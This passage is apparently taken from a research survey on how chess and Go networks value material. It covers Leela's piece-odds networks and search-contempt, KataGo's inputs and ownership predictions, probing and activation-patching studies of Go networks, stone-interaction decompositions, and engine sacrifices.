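Contempt worked less well when Leela started with more pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, a December 2024 post, ordinary networks seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and neglect the resulting pawn weaknesses. Contempt changes the interpretation of the network's predictions, but it can't correct predictions that are poor because the network was trained on few such positions.

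The developers therefore trained networks for odds games. Kolby Mcgowan, who generates some of the training games, explained in a forum discussion that a Leela network plays without some of its pieces against a network that imitates human players, and the two never switch colours. So the odds network learns to predict strong play for one side and human play for the other. Its value head also learns how often a player without a queen can beat a human-like opponent, whereas contempt only estimated this.

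In the same discussion, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman wrote that each network had trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Training from scratch would have taken millions, but the networks started from an existing strong one. By 6 December 2025, Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games on Lichess, 698,000 of them without a queen. That day's new queen-odds network, based on the larger BT4 design that Lin and colleagues studied, was about 50 Elo points stronger in tests against other programs.

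The 2024 post estimates the difficulty of each handicap by adding up the values of the missing pieces: 9.0 points for a queen, 4.6 for a rook, 7.0 for both bishops and 3.0 for a knight. Leela loses roughly 70 Elo for each point, so it loses about 210 Elo without a knight and about 630 without a queen, close to the 195 and 650 that Pav found in human games. It loses about another 100 Elo when it plays Black instead of White.

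Leela's earlier results don't fit this rule well. In early 2024, the developers estimated its Lichess rating in slower games at 2800 without a knight and 1800 without a queen. That difference of 1,000 rating points is about 167 per point of material, more than twice the later estimate. The programs used different networks, and the ordinary ones handled large handicaps poorly, so part of the rating loss without a queen came from the network's lack of experience playing without one.

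Estimates for the starting position also differ. With the pawn in front of the king's bishop as the unit, Kaufman gives 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen. Pav removed pieces from the starting position and had limited versions of Stockfish play each other, which gave 2.7, 2.9, 3.6 and 4.9. Both put the rook well below its usual 5, perhaps because it starts shut in behind its own pawns. Pav could not explain the queen's low value. A knight was worth 250 rating points in the same experiment, compared with 97 in the early moves of human games. Pav suggests that Stockfish may be better than humans at exploiting an extra piece. The side missing a knight from the start also has no compensation, while a human player who has lost one by move 10 may have gained something for it.

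### When more search makes Leela worse

An odds network can rate a position as playable and still lose that judgment during search. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested Leela without its queen against a fixed opponent, using different amounts of search per move:

| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
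| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

As ordinary Monte Carlo tree search runs, it gives a growing share of its visits to the replies that turn out best for the opponent. In the invented example, suppose 60% of the early visits go to the defence and the attack scores 36%. After thousands more visits, 95% go to the defence and the attack's score drops to 4.5%, below the 6% for exchanging rooks. The search in effect evaluates the attack against an opponent that searches as deeply as Leela does. Before Joshi's change, the developers therefore limited the queen-odds program to about 800 positions per move.

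Search-contempt searches Leela's own moves as usual, but at each of the opponent's turns it counts visits only up to a set limit, then freezes each reply's share of them. If three replies have received 30, 15 and 5 of the first 50 visits, the search then picks among them at random with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, however good or bad they turn out to be. This lets Leela search its own moves more deeply while still modelling an opponent who makes human mistakes.

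The change gained about 150 Elo points against people online, but a low limit can make the search miss a strong reply and blunder. By late 2025, according to Mcgowan, the developers split the visits at the opponent's turns between ordinary search and the frozen proportions, with the frozen share growing as the search went on. Even so, long searches eventually refuted Leela's own traps, and it stopped trying them.

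## Do stones and liberties play the same part in Go?

A stone in Go has much less value by itself than a piece in chess. All stones are alike, each player adds one per turn, and the winner is whoever controls more of the board at the end. Liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones, matter because a group is captured when it loses its last one. But a group can be safe with few liberties or lost with many. Researchers have found representations of eyes, capture threats and other Go concepts inside Go networks, and have shown that a single distant stone can reverse a network's choice of move. One team split KataGo's evaluation into the effects of single stones and of combinations, but could analyse only ten stones per position.

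### The rules

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid, and Black goes first. Stones never move. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group and share its liberties, which are the empty points next to the group. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can't fill either eye, because a stone placed there would have no liberties while the other eye stayed empty. A dead group is one that its owner can no longer save, even if it is still on the board. At the end, each player scores one for every point of the grid that their stones occupy or surround, and the surrounded points are called territory. White gets a bonus for moving second, called komi, typically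 7.5 points.

### Why counting stones says little

Go players alternate turns, so they have placed equally many stones, or Black has placed one more. Any larger difference in stones on the board comes from captures, which are rare in the opening. In chess, a lead in material is common and informative. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested yes-or-no features on 200,000 chess positions. The player to move had a clear advantage in half of them and a clear disadvantage in the other half. That player was ahead in material in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones.

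Captured stones matter in Go because of the points that change hands. If White captures two black stones that would otherwise have survived, Black loses two points and White gains two, a swing of four. A move elsewhere early in the game is usually worth more. A komi of about 7 makes the game roughly even, so moving first is worth about 7 points, and a player who passed on the first turn would give that advantage to the opponent, a swing of about 14. Saving two stones at this stage is therefore usually a mistake, unless they serve another purpose, such as keeping two enemy groups apart. Players routinely give up stones to gain a move elsewhere.

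The number of captures does not indicate the quality of play either. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that captures fall markedly as amateurs improve, because stronger players stop fighting for doomed groups. But between 1980 and 2026, professional play became more like that of AI programs mainly because more stones were captured.

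The effect of a capture threat depends just as much on the rest of the board. A move that leaves an enemy group with a single liberty is called an atari, and it threatens to capture the group on the next turn. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, used KataGo to build 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in where one stone stands, plus 500 separate positions. In one example, Black's atari threatens five white stones and would rescue four black ones. White has to respond, and Black then also gets to make an important move elsewhere. If one black stone stands on a different point, the white group has an extra liberty, so White can ignore Black's move and play elsewhere. These are KataGo's average win rates for the player to move, after a search of 1,000 positions per move:

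| Position | Playing next to the group | Playing the important move elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The move is an atari that the opponent must answer | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| One stone stands elsewhere, so the move is not an atari | 4.6% | 48.6% |
| The move is an atari, but the opponent can afford to lose the stones | 3.8% | 47.9% |

The move in the last row threatens to capture at least two stones but is still a losing mistake. Chen and colleagues kept only positions that showed these contrasts, so the table shows how much context can matter, not how often it does. Win rates also exaggerate small differences. In the last two rows, the better move needed to be ahead by only four points.

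The positions were meant to test LoGos, a language model that plays Go and explains its moves. After fine-tuning, LoGos seemed to assign value to capture threats in themselves. In the third type of position, it clearly preferred one of the two moves in only 45 of 500 cases. Among those 45, it preferred the move next to the group in 19 of the 26 cases where it had labelled that move an atari, and in 5 of the 19 where it had not. These numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label caused the preference.

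This dependence on context also explains why no one wrote a strong evaluation formula for Go like those that worked in chess. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such formulas failed because influence, territory and the survival of groups all depend on the whole position. Before neural networks, the best programs estimated a position's value by playing random games from it, but they stalled below professional strength.

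### What KataGo receives and predicts

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), which mastered Go through self-play alone, has a value head that estimates only the chance of winning. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so training doesn't reward the network for keeping stones it doesn't need.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) explains that KataGo differs from AlphaZero in both its inputs and its outputs. The network receives 18 yes-or-no values for each point on the board. Two give the owner of any stone there, and three mark whether the stone's group has exactly one, two or three liberties. Others mark recent moves, stones that the opponent can capture by force in a pattern called a ladder, and areas that are safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes there. KataGo therefore starts with information about capture that AlphaZero had to learn. But the liberty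 inputs stop at three, so the network has to learn to distinguish between larger numbers, which may matter for the large encircling groups that it sometimes misjudges.

Besides the result, KataGo predicts the final difference in score and an ownership map, which gives each point a value between −1 (the opponent will control it) and +1 (the player to move will). For Black, the expected final lead is

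$$\text{lead} = \sum_{l} o_l - \text{komi}$$

where *o<sub>l</sub>* is Black's predicted ownership of point *l*. A black stone in a nearly safe group might stand on a point with an ownership of +0.9, and a black stone in a nearly dead group on one with −0.9. The sum is as simple as Shannon's formula for chess, and it is exact because the rules define the score this way. But every term is itself a prediction that depends on the surrounding position, and no term assigns a fixed value to a stone.

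Wu added the extra predictions because the result of a game contains very little information. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership map has large errors at those points. Wu also trained versions of KataGo without some of its components for about two days each. Without the ownership and score predictions, the program was 190 Elo points weaker and took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength as the full version. Without the Go-specific inputs and two small endgame adjustments, it was 161 points weaker and took 1.55 times as long. Networks can therefore learn Go without being given liberties, but they learn more slowly.

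KataGo's search also takes the margin into account. It maximises the average of

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

where *x* is the final lead, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the lead the network predicts at the start of the search, *b* is the width of the board, and *c* was 0.5 at first and 0.4 later. If *x*<sub>0</sub> is zero and *c* is 0.4, a win by 20 points scores 1.21, a win by half a point scores 1.01, and a loss by half a point scores −1.01. A 90% chance of winning by 20 points, with a half-point loss otherwise, is then worth about as much as a 99% chance of winning by half a point. KataGo will give up points for safety, but only at a price. AlphaGo Zero would accept the smaller win for any chance above 90%.

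### Go concepts in other networks

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) looked for Go concepts using 458,182 comments on 9,524 full-size games, mostly written by volunteers reviewing weaker players' games. They recorded which of 30 common Go terms each comment mentioned. They also wrote rules to detect four patterns directly on the board: eyes, ladders, walls (four stones in a row) and cuts (moves that separate two groups).

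They then trained linear probes on every layer of two networks that choose moves. One had learned to imitate 228,000 games. The other was ELF OpenGo, Facebook's self-play program, which resembles AlphaGo Zero. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen position with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Concept | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
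| "Ko" in the comment (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Wall" in the comment | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| "Atari" in the comment | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" in the comment | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Cut" in the comment | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Average for the patterns that rules detect | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Probes detected the patterns best in early layers and the terms in reviewers' comments best in later ones. Reviewers rarely mention every atari on the board, and probably choose the ones that matter. The later layers may therefore contain information about which threats are important, though Tomlin and colleagues conclude only that these layers encode more abstract concepts.

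The imitation network's input includes liberty counts, but ELF OpenGo's does not. Probes still predicted mentions of atari slightly better from ELF OpenGo, which suggests that it computes something about liberties from the stones. ELF OpenGo is also a much stronger player, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs. Tomlin and colleagues studied how the networks choose moves, so their results don't show whether atari or eyes affect the predicted winner.

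### How one distant stone decides a ladder

In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly puts a group in atari and the defender extends it each time, forming a staircase of stones across the board. When the staircase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the group. But if one of the defender's stones already lies in its path, the group can connect to that stone and escape. Go players call such a stone a ladder breaker.

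Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, handles ladder breakers. The network's input contains no liberty counts or ladder information. Du made 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a ladder breaker. The policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

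To find which part of the network was responsible, Du copied activations from the board with the breaker into the network's calculation for the board without it. The effect of such a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 100% if it has the full effect of adding the stone. The network has 40 blocks with 256 channels each. Patching just one channel, number 118, in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

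Information can travel only two points per block in each direction, and Du found that the network registers the breaker almost as soon as information about it can reach the relevant part of the board. Channel 118 does not detect ladders. When Du moved a black stone so that the board no longer had a ladder, the channel's activations hardly changed, but the policy output changed completely. The breaker must therefore become important in later calculations that combine it with the ladder. It is still unclear how the network forms channel 118, since 154 contributing components Du identified accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

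These experiments used one direction of ladder and measured the choice of move, not the value head. They still give a clear example of conditional value, because a distant stone can save a whole group when there is a ladder but do nothing for it otherwise.

### Why eyes may be simpler than liberties

A comment on Du's post, apparently by Wu, explains why a network might not count liberties literally. The outcome of a fight depends on how many moves the opponent needs to capture the group. For example, a group may have two liberties, one of which is an eye, while the opponent can fill the other only after a preparatory move, because a stone placed there sooner would be captured. Capturing this group takes three moves, not two. The number can also depend on which enemy group it is fighting. Training a network to predict results encourages it to learn this more flexible count, and it may learn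 a collection of rules of thumb that usually work. Go players have found positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari.

A group with two eyes is almost always alive whatever surrounds it, so a network can safely treat its points as settled. A group with many liberties may still be dead if it has no eyes and living enemy groups surround it. Of the features considered here, two eyes come closest to having a value that doesn't depend on context, although the evidence for this comes from Go knowledge and informal tests, not from measurements of the value head.

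The comment also describes an earlier, smaller network trained only to predict human moves. One of its layers contained patterns that closely resembled predicted territory, so networks seem to learn about control of the board even without being trained to predict the winner.

### How groups affect one another

A group's value also depends on other groups, and Cerioli and colleagues used KataGo's ownership map to measure how strongly. They placed a stone at a random empty point and recorded how the predicted ownership changed around each group and in each contested area. Two groups whose ownership changes together are probably linked, for example because saving one would doom the other. They measured each link by multiplying the two changes, averaging the product over several random stones, and weighting it by distance and liberties. They then combined all the links into a single number for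 the position, which they call its strategic tension.

Most of the tension came from links between a group and a contested empty area, and much less came from links between two groups. This is weak evidence that open space matters more than the groups themselves, because the formula makes the result likely. When a group has more liberties, the formula gives more weight to its links with empty areas and less weight to its links with other groups. If the ownership changes and distance are equal, a link between a group with four liberties and a contested area of 20 points counts about 37 times as much as a link between two groups with four liberties each. In 70 games between AlphaGo and professionals, changes in tension explained only about 2% of the variation in changes in win rate.

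### Splitting an evaluation into combinations of stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, measured how much particular stones and combinations contribute to KataGo's predicted result. The procedure starts like this:

1. KataGo plays against itself to produce a position.
2. The researchers select ten stones, five of each colour, and leave all the others in place.
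3. They remove every possible subset of the ten, which gives 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 boards.
4. For each board, they record *v*, White's win log-odds according to the value network.

The interaction of a set of stones *S* is the part of the evaluation that appears only when all of them are on the board:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

Here *x<sub>T</sub>* is the board when only those of the ten stones that are in *T* remain, and |*S*| is the number of stones in *S*. For one stone, the formula gives the change in the evaluation from adding that stone. For two stones, it gives the change from adding both, minus the changes from adding each one alone. Larger sets follow the same pattern.

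In this example with invented numbers, white stones *a* and *b* can connect, and the black stone *c* cuts them apart.

| Selected stones on the board | *v* | Interaction of these stones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | not applicable |
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *c* | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| *a*, *b* | 1.6 | 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6 |
| *a*, *c* | 0.0 | 0.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.0 |
| *b*, *c* | 0.0 | 0.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.0 |
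| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.3 | 0.3 − 1.6 − 0.0 − 0.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.8 |

The white stones *a* and *b* are worth 0.5 each and another 0.6 together, because they connect. When the cutting stone *c* is also present, the cut lowers White's evaluation by 0.8. All the terms, including the value of *c* itself, add up to 0.3, the evaluation of the full board. Stone *a* adds 1.1 if only *b* is there, 0.5 if only *c* is there, and 0.3 if both are. The 0.6 for the pair is an interaction term, like the product of material and attack in the earlier formula with conditional value.

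In Go, though, either of two stones is sometimes enough to save a group. Suppose either stone raises *v* by 1 and having both also raises it by 1. The formula needs three interactions to describe this, +1 for each stone and −1 for the pair. Zhou and colleagues therefore added "or" interactions, which take effect when at least one stone in the set is present, so a single interaction of +1 is enough. They divided the evaluation between the two kinds in the way that minimized the total size of all the interactions.

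Small errors in the network's output are also a problem, because calculating the interaction of all ten stones involves adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the result is 32 times that of a single output. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the fit adjust each output by up to 0.38, which is enough to change a 50% chance of winning to 59%.

### What the combinations show

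In 50 positions, more than 90% of the interactions had only small effects. That still leaves roughly 100 to 250 substantial interactions per position, which Zhou and colleagues considered too many for people to learn from. The small number of strong interactions is partly a property of KataGo and partly a result of the fitting method, which favours explanations with the smallest total size.

The researchers also compared boards on which one colour had more of the ten stones. White's average log-odds rose with White's surplus, but levelled off when either colour's surplus was large. Since these are log-odds and not probabilities, compression near 0 and 100% doesn't explain the levelling off. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to training, since players in real games usually have similar numbers of stones on the board. There were some exceptions in the KataGo training run that Wu describes, where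 Black got free extra moves at the start of 5% of games, but never more than three on a full-size board.

Levelling off can create interactions that don't depend on the stones' shape. Suppose one extra white stone raises *v* to 1.0 and two raise it to 1.6, wherever they stand. Every pair then has an interaction of 1.6 − 1.0 − 1.0 = −0.4, even if the two stones are on opposite sides of the board. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a fitted average for each surplus before calculating the interactions, which made the interactions of large combinations much weaker. But the correction also removes the average value of an extra stone, which is the closest equivalent to the value of a pawn or knight in chess. The corrected interactions measure how much better or worse particular stones are than the average for their surplus.

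Professional Go players then helped choose 50 combinations to study. Each combination's score includes its own interaction and a share of every larger interaction that contains it:

$$\varphi(T) = \sum_{S \supseteq T} \frac{|T|}{|S|}\left[I_{\text{and}}(S) + I_{\text{or}}(S)\right]$$

A single stone's score is its Shapley value. In one position, the combination of stones 1, 2, 3 and 4 scored +1.34 for White, and replacing stone 4 with stone 9 changed the score to −1.71. This is less surprising if stones 4 and 9 have different colours, but the professionals could not explain the scores in terms of familiar shapes. In another position, replacing one stone in a combination of three changed the score from +1.00 to −1.15.

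A score of −1.71 means that the interactions involving all four stones favour Black. Interactions among some of them may favour White, so the score doesn't mean that Black is winning with those four stones on the board. In the invented example, the combination of *a*, *b* and *c* scores −0.8, although White is ahead at +0.3 when all three are present.

Other results agreed with the professionals' views. Adding a particular white stone to a combination of two white stones and one black stone lowered the combination's score for White, and the professionals also considered that stone a poor move. This agreement is only suggestive, because the larger combination's score leaves out every interaction that doesn't include the added stone, so it can fall even if the stone helps White. The professionals were also co-authors.

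### What ten stones leave out

Limiting the calculation to ten stones keeps it manageable, since 16 stones would need 65,536 boards and 100 stones about 10<sup>30</sup>. But a middle-game Go position can contain more than 100 stones, and the method treats all but ten of them as a fixed background.

This makes the single-stone effects hard to interpret. Suppose a white stone saves a group of six others. If the six are among the ten selected, the method attributes most of the stone's value to a combination, but if they are part of the background, it attributes that value to the stone alone. A large single-stone effect is therefore not evidence that the stone's value is independent of the stones around it, and a different selection from the same position could give a different balance between single stones and combinations. The method also can't detect a combination of more than ten stones,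 such as a long group whose survival depends on all of them.

Removing a stone also changes liberties, because the empty point becomes a liberty for every neighbouring group, including the opponent's. The measured effect of a stone therefore includes the liberties it takes from enemy groups and those it adds to or takes from its own, and the analysis doesn't separate these effects. A direct test of liberties would compare boards on which a group has the same stones but a different number of liberties. Chen and colleagues' pairs come close, since relocating one stone gives a group an extra liberty, but the study measured the effect on a move's win rate after search, not on the value network alone.

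## What does a sacrifice show about how the network values material?

AlphaZero gave up pawns and pieces against Stockfish for advantages that helped it only many moves later. These sacrifices show that material doesn't override everything else in its evaluation. Its developers also took them as a sign that the evaluation depends on context, but a program that gives a knight the same value in every position will also sacrifice one when it values the attack more. Some sacrifices have little to do with evaluation because the search has already found a way to win the piece back.

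### The matches with Stockfish

DeepMind's 2017 match had 100 games, played at one minute per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer match under tournament conditions, in which each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with a library of prepared openings.

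In several games, AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage. Silver and colleagues thought this suggested "a more fluid, context-dependent positional evaluation" than earlier, rule-based programs had.

Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied the games for DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), stressed how the program keeps its own pieces mobile and restricts its opponent's. According to the announcement, AlphaZero also seems to place less value on material than people do. Sadler and Regan (2019) devote a chapter of *Game Changer* to sacrifices for "time, space and damage" in attacks on the king, and pay particular attention to how AlphaZero restricts the enemy king's movement. DeepMind gave them unpublished games and evaluations, and they chose instructive examples, so the book is a better guide to what the sacrifices looked like than to how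 common they were.

In *Game changer*, a review of the book of the same name, Keene (2019) discusses a game from the 2017 match. AlphaZero, playing White, let Stockfish take a central pawn on move 8 and had not won it back by move 15. By then, White's pawn on e5 kept Black's knight from returning safely to f6, so the knight stood at the edge of the board, and White's queen was on g4, close to the black king.

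Some of these sacrifices bring a benefit only after many moves. In one position from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study in which four top grandmasters tried to learn ideas from AlphaZero, AlphaZero is a pawn down. Without trying to regain the pawn, it gradually advances the pawns in front of its own king, while Black has nothing active to do. According to the study, AlphaZero's training includes no penalty for winning slowly. A sacrifice that wins on move 90 therefore counts for as much as one that wins on move 30.

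### A win with two rooks missing

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) includes an annotated game by MAV-MCTS, a DeepMind program that combines a language model trained on board games with Monte Carlo tree search. It played White against Stockfish. The material column uses the plain 1-3-3-5-9 count:

| After | What White has just given and received | White's material | Annotators' verdict |
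|---|---|---|---|
| 8...Bxd4 | A central pawn | −1 | Compensation unclear to a human eye; White will probably be unable to castle |
| 12...Qxa1+ | A pawn and a rook for a bishop | −4 | A deliberate sacrifice |
| 14...Qxh1 | The other rook | −9 | A deliberate sacrifice |
| 16...dxc6 | A bishop for a knight and a pawn | −8 | Black is lost after White's next move, 17.g6 |
| 19...cxd5 | A knight for a pawn | −10 | |
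| 21.Qxe6 | Nothing for a bishop | −7 | White wins |

At the end White threatened checkmate on f7. Black's queen and rooks were too far from the king, or too boxed in, to help.

Stockfish searched 50,000 to 90,000 positions per second, roughly a thousandth of its speed in the 2017 match, and a stronger defender might have refuted the attack. The game is evidence of what the program would sacrifice, but not that the sacrifice was correct.

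### How often programs sacrifice

Counting sacrifices requires a definition that a computer can apply. *Matilda* (2026), a study of chess search guided by human moves, labels positions by many themes but deliberately leaves out sacrifices. Whether a player has really lost material depends on how far ahead one looks, and whether the player has compensation is a matter of judgment.

Stefan Pohl, who runs long tournaments between chess programs, has a tool that finds sacrifices by searching won games for stretches in which the winner was behind in material for eight half-moves (moves by one side) in a row. In *The Engine Aggressiveness Score Ratinglist* (Pohl, 2025), sixteen leading programs had such a stretch in 7% to 22% of their wins. Sacrifices worth three pawns or more appeared in at most 3.6% of their wins, so most of what the tool finds is a deficit of one or two pawns.

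The chess programmer Ed Schröder ran the same tool on his own tournaments and posted the results in the discussion of Pohl's *EAS-Tool V6.0* in September 2025. These figures are from one of them:

| Program | Evaluation | Share of wins with a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Patricia 5.0 | Neural network, aggressive style | 51.5% |
| Stockfish 17.1 | Neural network | 23.8% |
| Last Stockfish with a hand-written formula | Formula | 3.2% |
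| Seer 2.6.0 | Neural network | 1.4% |
| Obsidian 8.0 | Neural network | 1.3% |

Stockfish sacrificed far more often with a network than with its formula. But Seer and Obsidian, which also use networks, sacrificed less often than Stockfish did with the formula, so a learned evaluation doesn't by itself lead to frequent sacrifices.

The sacrifice rate also depends on the opposition. Stockfish 17.1 sacrificed in 22% of its wins in Pohl's 2025 list and 24% in Schröder's tournament, but only 15% in the long games against Stockfish 19 that Pohl (2026) reports. Stockfish 19 sacrificed in 10% of its wins. These counts leave out sacrifices that failed, since the tool only processes wins.

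### Kramnik's comparison of training checkpoints

McGrath and colleagues report Kramnik's blind review of games between saved copies of AlphaZero. He found that the copy from 32,000 steps underestimated the 64,000-step copy's long-term sacrifices, overestimated its own attacks and drifted into lost positions.

In the next pairing, however, the copy from 128,000 steps sometimes accepted the material that the 64,000-step copy offered, defended well, kept the extra piece and won. Kramnik thought the later copy understood much more deeply which attacks would succeed, but he saw less difference between the two in quiet positions and endgames.

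The tendency to sacrifice didn't simply grow with training. The 64,000-step copy made sacrifices that worked against a weaker defender and failed against a better one. In those games, the two copies' evaluations differed on whether the attack was worth more than the piece. Kramnik's account suggests that the later copy evaluated the attacks more accurately, though the value it gave the piece could also have changed.

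### Search, policy or value

A program that counted only pieces would still give up its queen if its search found a checkmate three moves later, or a way to win back the queen plus a rook. Pohl's rule doesn't always distinguish these cases. Schröder found a game that the tool had labelled a queen sacrifice, although the player won the queen back on the ninth half-move.

In *Aggression Test* (2024), the forum thread where Schröder raised this example, Christopher Whittington proposed a stricter test. It uses the line of play that the program itself expects:

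1. The program's move is not a capture.
2. The opponent's reply is a capture that puts the program behind in material.
3. At the end of the expected line, the program has not recaptured and is still behind.
4. The program nevertheless rates that final position as better for itself, without having found a checkmate.

A sacrifice that meets all four conditions depends on the evaluation, because the program has not won the material back by the end of its calculation. Whittington expected the strongest programs to produce the most false positives under looser rules, because they search further ahead and so win material back later.

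AlphaZero's long sacrifices are probably of this kind. Mackenzie argues in *How AlphaZero Wins* that it judged them without exact calculation, because it examined far fewer positions than Stockfish. This is some evidence, but AlphaZero could still have looked far ahead along a few lines, since its policy head helps it search that way.

The policy head can also produce a sacrifice more directly. If the search often found during training that a bishop capture next to the king led to mate, the policy head will rate similar captures as likely. When two moves have nearly the same value, the higher probability can decide which one the program plays.

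When a program is already winning, several moves often have nearly the same estimated chance of winning. In *Engine Snacks! To sac or not to sac?*, Sadler is struck by how easily engines that are ahead give up a rook for a knight or bishop, in positions that they then assess as +3. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the win log-odds by 1. In a level position, the chance of winning falls from 50% to 27%, but if the log-odds start at 5, it falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%. A small error in the value head or a mild preference in the policy head could outweigh that smaller drop. Sacrifices in won positions are therefore poor evidence of how much the network values material.

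Removing the search isolates a learned evaluation most cleanly. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes the searchless transformer that Lomasov and colleagues later probed. Players of national master strength or above reviewed its games and found that it often gave up material for long-term gains, especially to expose the enemy king.

On move 11 of one game, the network, playing White, captured a pawn beside the black king with its knight, and the king took the knight. This left White two points behind in material. The deficit grew to three when White gave up another pawn to open lines, and later to four. Stockfish rated the sacrifice as unjustified, but Black had only a narrow path to safety and blundered on move 17. On move 24, White was still four points behind but one move from checkmate.

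The network made this sacrifice without looking ahead, so it must have valued the attack more than the missing piece. Stockfish disagreed, which makes it clearer that the evaluation came from the network itself, since the network was trained to predict Stockfish's assessments. In another game it gave up a rook for a knight, apparently because it evaluated its own position as better, but its evaluation reversed one move later. Its Lichess rating was 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs, which were better at refuting such moves.

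The same study compared the playing strength and speed of AlphaZero using its policy head alone, its value head alone, and 400 search simulations per move. Testing all three versions on the same set of positions with a sound sacrifice available would show which part of the program finds the sacrifice.

### A fixed price also allows sacrifices

Even if a sacrifice does come from the value head, the network could still give material a fixed value, as in the earlier example of a knight given up for an attack. If losing a knight always lowers White's log-odds of winning by 1.8 and the attack raises them by 2.3, White's chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%.

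What the sacrifice does rule out is an evaluation in which material always comes first, so that no attack could make up for a missing knight. (This assumes that the search had not found a way to win the knight back.) The choice shows that the compensation outweighed the price on this occasion, but it reveals neither amount. There are at least three ways to arrive at the same 62%:

| Position for White | Ordinary fixed price | Low fixed price | Price that depends on the attack |
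|---|---|---|---|
| Knight on the board, no attack | 0.0 (50%) | 0.0 (50%) | 0.0 (50%) |
| Knight missing, no attack | −1.8 (14%) | −0.9 (29%) | −1.8 (14%) |
| Knight on the board, attack | 2.3 (91%) | 1.4 (80%) | 1.4 (80%) |
| Knight missing, attack | 0.5 (62%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.5 (62%) |

The sacrifice takes White from the first row to the last, where the three evaluations agree. In the second column the knight has a low value with or without an attack, which would match the remark that AlphaZero places less value on material. The piece values that McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero can't rule this out, because they are only relative to the value of a pawn. The third column is the only one in which an attack lowers the knight's value, from 1.8 to 0.9.

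Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, which was close to a plain sum, also allowed sacrifices. In the first example game that Silver and colleagues published from the 2017 match, Stockfish played White and gave up a knight for two pawns on moves 13 and 14. Ten moves later it was still a point behind by the usual count, and it went on to lose. In *Whole-board play!*, Sadler (2025) writes that a rook-for-minor-piece sacrifice in that year's final between Stockfish and Leela reminded him of a Stockfish game from 2020, when the program still used its hand-written evaluation.

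### Comparing four positions

Telling the columns apart takes all four rows. Writing *v* for the network's win log-odds, the quantity to compute is

$$I = v(\text{no knight, attack}) - v(\text{no knight, no attack}) - v(\text{knight, attack}) + v(\text{knight, no attack})$$

This is zero if the knight has a fixed value, high or low. In the third column it is 0.5 + 1.8 − 1.4 + 0 = 0.9, which is how much less the knight is worth when White has the attack. The position in the third row never arises in the game, because White got the attack by giving up the knight, so a researcher has to construct it by putting the knight back.

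Comparing two similar positions isn't enough to show how the network values material. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* gives an example in which AlphaZero plans to sacrifice White's queen. It first moves a bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. With the pawn on h6, the black king is vulnerable and White comes out better. If White plays the bishop to e3 at once, the pawn stays on h7 and the same sacrifice loses.

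One step by a pawn decides whether the sacrifice works. That step can't have a large fixed value, because Black plays it in many ordinary games without ending up worse, so its effect must depend on the other pieces. But White is missing the queen in both positions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the queen's own value changed. The pawn on h6 may have made the attack stronger while the queen's value stayed the same. Finding out would require evaluating both positions again with the queen restored.

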